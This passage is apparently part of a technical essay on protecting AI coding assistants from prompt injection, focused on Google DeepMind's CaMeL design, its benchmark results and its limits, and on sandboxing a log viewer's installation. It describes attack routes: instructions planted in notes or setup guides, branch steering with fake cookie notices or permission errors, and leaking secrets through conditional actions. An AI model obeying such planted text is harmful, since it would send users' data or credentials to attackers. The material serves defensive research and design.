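CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a well-developed version of "code, then execute". It builds on the pattern that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Under that pattern, an attacker can still change the data that a planned step uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, so nothing in them can add a step. But a malicious instruction in the notes can make the isolated model, which does read them, return the attacker's address, and the document will be sent there.

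CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where each piece of data came from:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls an isolated model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
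5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. The system can also ask the user.

For the log viewer, the program might look like this:

```
page = fetch(guide_address)
name = ask_isolated_model("Which package does this page name?", page)
install(name)
```

A malicious sentence on the page could change the value of "name", but it couldn't add a fourth line to the program. The interpreter tracks that "name" came from an untrusted page, so a policy on "install" can block the call or require the developer's approval.

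According to Willison, CaMeL was the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration. The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is still not fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and the paper predicts that user fatigue will be a problem.

### The cost in completed tasks

The usual test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking and other tasks with attacks planted in the data. The highest estimate of how many harmless tasks CaMeL can complete is more than twice the lowest.

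| Source | Tasks | Completed by CaMeL | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's own evaluation, as Tallam and Miller report it | AgentDojo | 67% | Not given |
| *SecureClaw* | 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 16 banking tasks, three runs each | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | The same 16 tasks | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |

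The lower figures come from researchers who were comparing CaMeL with their own systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's code, which completed 29 of 97 tasks (30%), while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. The models also differed, so 30% probably isn't the best CaMeL could do. Still, CaMeL failed at least a third of the tasks in all three evaluations, often because a policy forbade something the user wanted.

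In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies on and off, so their results also indicate which part of the design stops the attacks. Fixing the plan in advance stopped all but five attacks. Adding the policies stopped those five but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The attack counts in the table combine two models and include only completed runs.

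The fixed plan would give less protection to a log viewer's installation than to the tasks in the banking test. In about two-thirds of that test's pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never include, such as a payment tool in a task that only summarises transactions. An installation plan normally includes a terminal, which an attacker can use to do almost anything.

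*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to assistants that operate a graphical screen. The planner writes every branch in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. These plans average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. The system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counts as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%.

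Foerster and colleagues also found a weakness they call branch steering. An attacker can't add a branch to the plan but can trick the assistant into taking the wrong one, for example with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The visitor who plants a false permission error in the log could trigger a branch that says "if the viewer can't read the folder, open the folder to everyone".

### When the plan comes from the guide

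CaMeL treats the user's request and the outputs of some tools as trusted. Whether that assumption suits a setup guide depends on how the guide reaches the planner.

If the developer pastes the guide into the chat, the planner reads it as part of the request. A hostile step then goes into the plan with the user's full authority, which defeats the purpose of isolating the planner.

If the developer gives only an address, the planner has to work from what it already knows and use the guide to fill in details, as in the three-line program. This is a secure way to install well-known software, but the planner doesn't know which steps to write for obscure software.

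The planner could also write a program that reads the guide and carries out whatever steps it finds. This happened in Garby and colleagues' tests, when one banking task told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies turned off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, and the attacker's instructions got through in two runs. Foerster and colleagues call such cases a fundamental limitation of these designs, because "the required action sequence itself is specified in untrusted data".

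Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, instead lets its plans "endorse" an untrusted value, or explicitly declare it trusted. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the harmless banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent also couldn't do harmless tasks that depended on a file. CaMeL's developers put this kind of attack outside their threat model, but it is the main threat to someone following a setup guide.

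### What data-flow rules still stop

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two properties. Instruction integrity means that every action traces back to an instruction from the user. Data-flow integrity means that private data doesn't go to unauthorised destinations. A developer who tells the assistant to follow an outsider's guide gives up most of the instruction integrity but can keep the data-flow integrity.

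To prevent the credentials upload, the runtime labels the file's contents as secret when the assistant reads them, then blocks any tool call that would send them to an address the developer hasn't approved. The rule depends only on the label and the destination, so it works equally well whether the step came from the developer, an honest publisher or a thief.

Garby and colleagues have a mathematical proof that supports this. In their system, the guarantee holds even if a fully compromised model wrote the plan, provided that the plan contains no endorsements and the tools check the labels correctly. An assistant should therefore be able to run a guide's steps under the same rules, with only the developer allowed to endorse anything. The table shows what this would achieve for the log viewer.

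| Harmful step | What the data-flow rules do | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the credentials file | Block it | Correct labels on secret files |
| Upload the diagnostic logs | Block it until the developer approves the destination | A request that names the files and the address |
| Install a package with the wrong name | Refuse every name that comes from a guide, or ask | An independent check of the name |
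| Install a package that steals files when it runs | Nothing, once the package is running | A sandbox |
| Delete or weaken a setting | Nothing, if the rules cover only private data | A backup, or approval of the change |

The rules protect secrets well but do little to protect the machine. The third row is the most difficult case because a package name from a guide is always untrusted. A strict policy would block every installation, and a looser one would depend on the developer knowing the right name.

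The interpreter can use labels to track data only while its own program is handling that data, which explains the fourth row. Once the new package starts, it can open files and connections without going through the interpreter, so the sandbox still has to limit it.

An untrusted plan can also leak a secret without sending it, by taking one visible action if the secret has a certain value and a different action otherwise. CaMeL blocks the simplest version of this, but Garby and colleagues found a variation that it misses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes that labels that track data but not the decisions based on it aren't enough for every plan. An honest planner would write such a plan only by accident, but an attacker writing a guide could do it deliberately, so systems that let a guide dictate the steps need stricter tracking than CaMeL's.

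Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check on the whole plan before any of it runs. Their system converts the program into a map of every path it could take, then tests each path against rules about order. A rule for the log viewer might be:

*Always (settings changed ⇒ backup already made)*

If a path through the program breaks the rule, the system reports that path and prompts the planner to repair the program. This check could also catch harm that is split across steps. It can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also needs each step's effects to be visible, so it could not check a step that just runs an unfamiliar program.

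*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) argues that when several assistants work together, protecting each one with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. It proposes a version of CaMeL designed for groups.

### Installing software without giving it the whole machine

Developers may object that an installation needs the access that a sandbox denies, such as permission to add programs, change system settings and start services. Apache Magpie's setup partly supports this objection, because GitHub's command-line tool has to run outside the sandbox to reach its login details. Magpie also offers skills that have an assistant install the secure setup. Some of that work needs administrator rights, which the skills request step by step, and the installation necessarily starts before the full protection exists.

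If an installation command fails inside the sandbox, the assistant can ask to run it outside. Magpie adds a prominent banner to that request, but a developer who just wants the log viewer to work may still agree. The command then runs without the sandbox's limits on files and the network.

It is often better to change where or when the installation happens. For example, the developer can use a disposable machine that holds no credentials, either a virtual machine or a rented server, give the assistant full control of it, and delete it afterwards. The log viewer could also stay on that machine permanently, with access to a copy of the logs. If the developer only tests the guide there before repeating it on the laptop, the test may miss a package that does harm only under particular conditions.

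Another option is to give access in stages, so that the viewer never has private data and an outside connection at the same time.

| Stage | Network access | Files within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Download the package | The registry only | An empty folder |
| Install it | None | The same folder |
| Run it | None beyond the laptop | The logs (read only) and the viewer's settings |

Magpie similarly has a developer download a data file for one of its development tools once, from a terminal outside the sandbox. The tool verifies the file's hash, and later sessions use the saved copy without a new network permission. Some packages download more files during installation, so their publishers would have to list those files in advance.

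The stages protect the laptop only if the viewer stays confined. If the developer later starts the viewer from an ordinary terminal, it has full access again. Magpie lets sandboxed commands read one folder of tools but never write to it, because programs from that folder also run outside the sandbox. The background service in step 6 also needs to be confined, and could run under its own account with permission only to read the logs.

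When the assistant has to modify the laptop, the runtime can make the change reversible. Before step 3, it can copy the settings file or take a snapshot of the whole system, and store that backup where the assistant can't change it. A backup helps only if somebody notices the problem, and restoring it can't undo an upload, so credentials still have to be kept where the assistant can't access them.

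Staged access should be enough for a log viewer, with little inconvenience. It is less suitable for software that has to change the operating system, such as a device driver or a VPN client. The developer can first try the guide for such software on a disposable machine, but the final installation will still depend on a trustworthy publisher, careful approval and a good backup.
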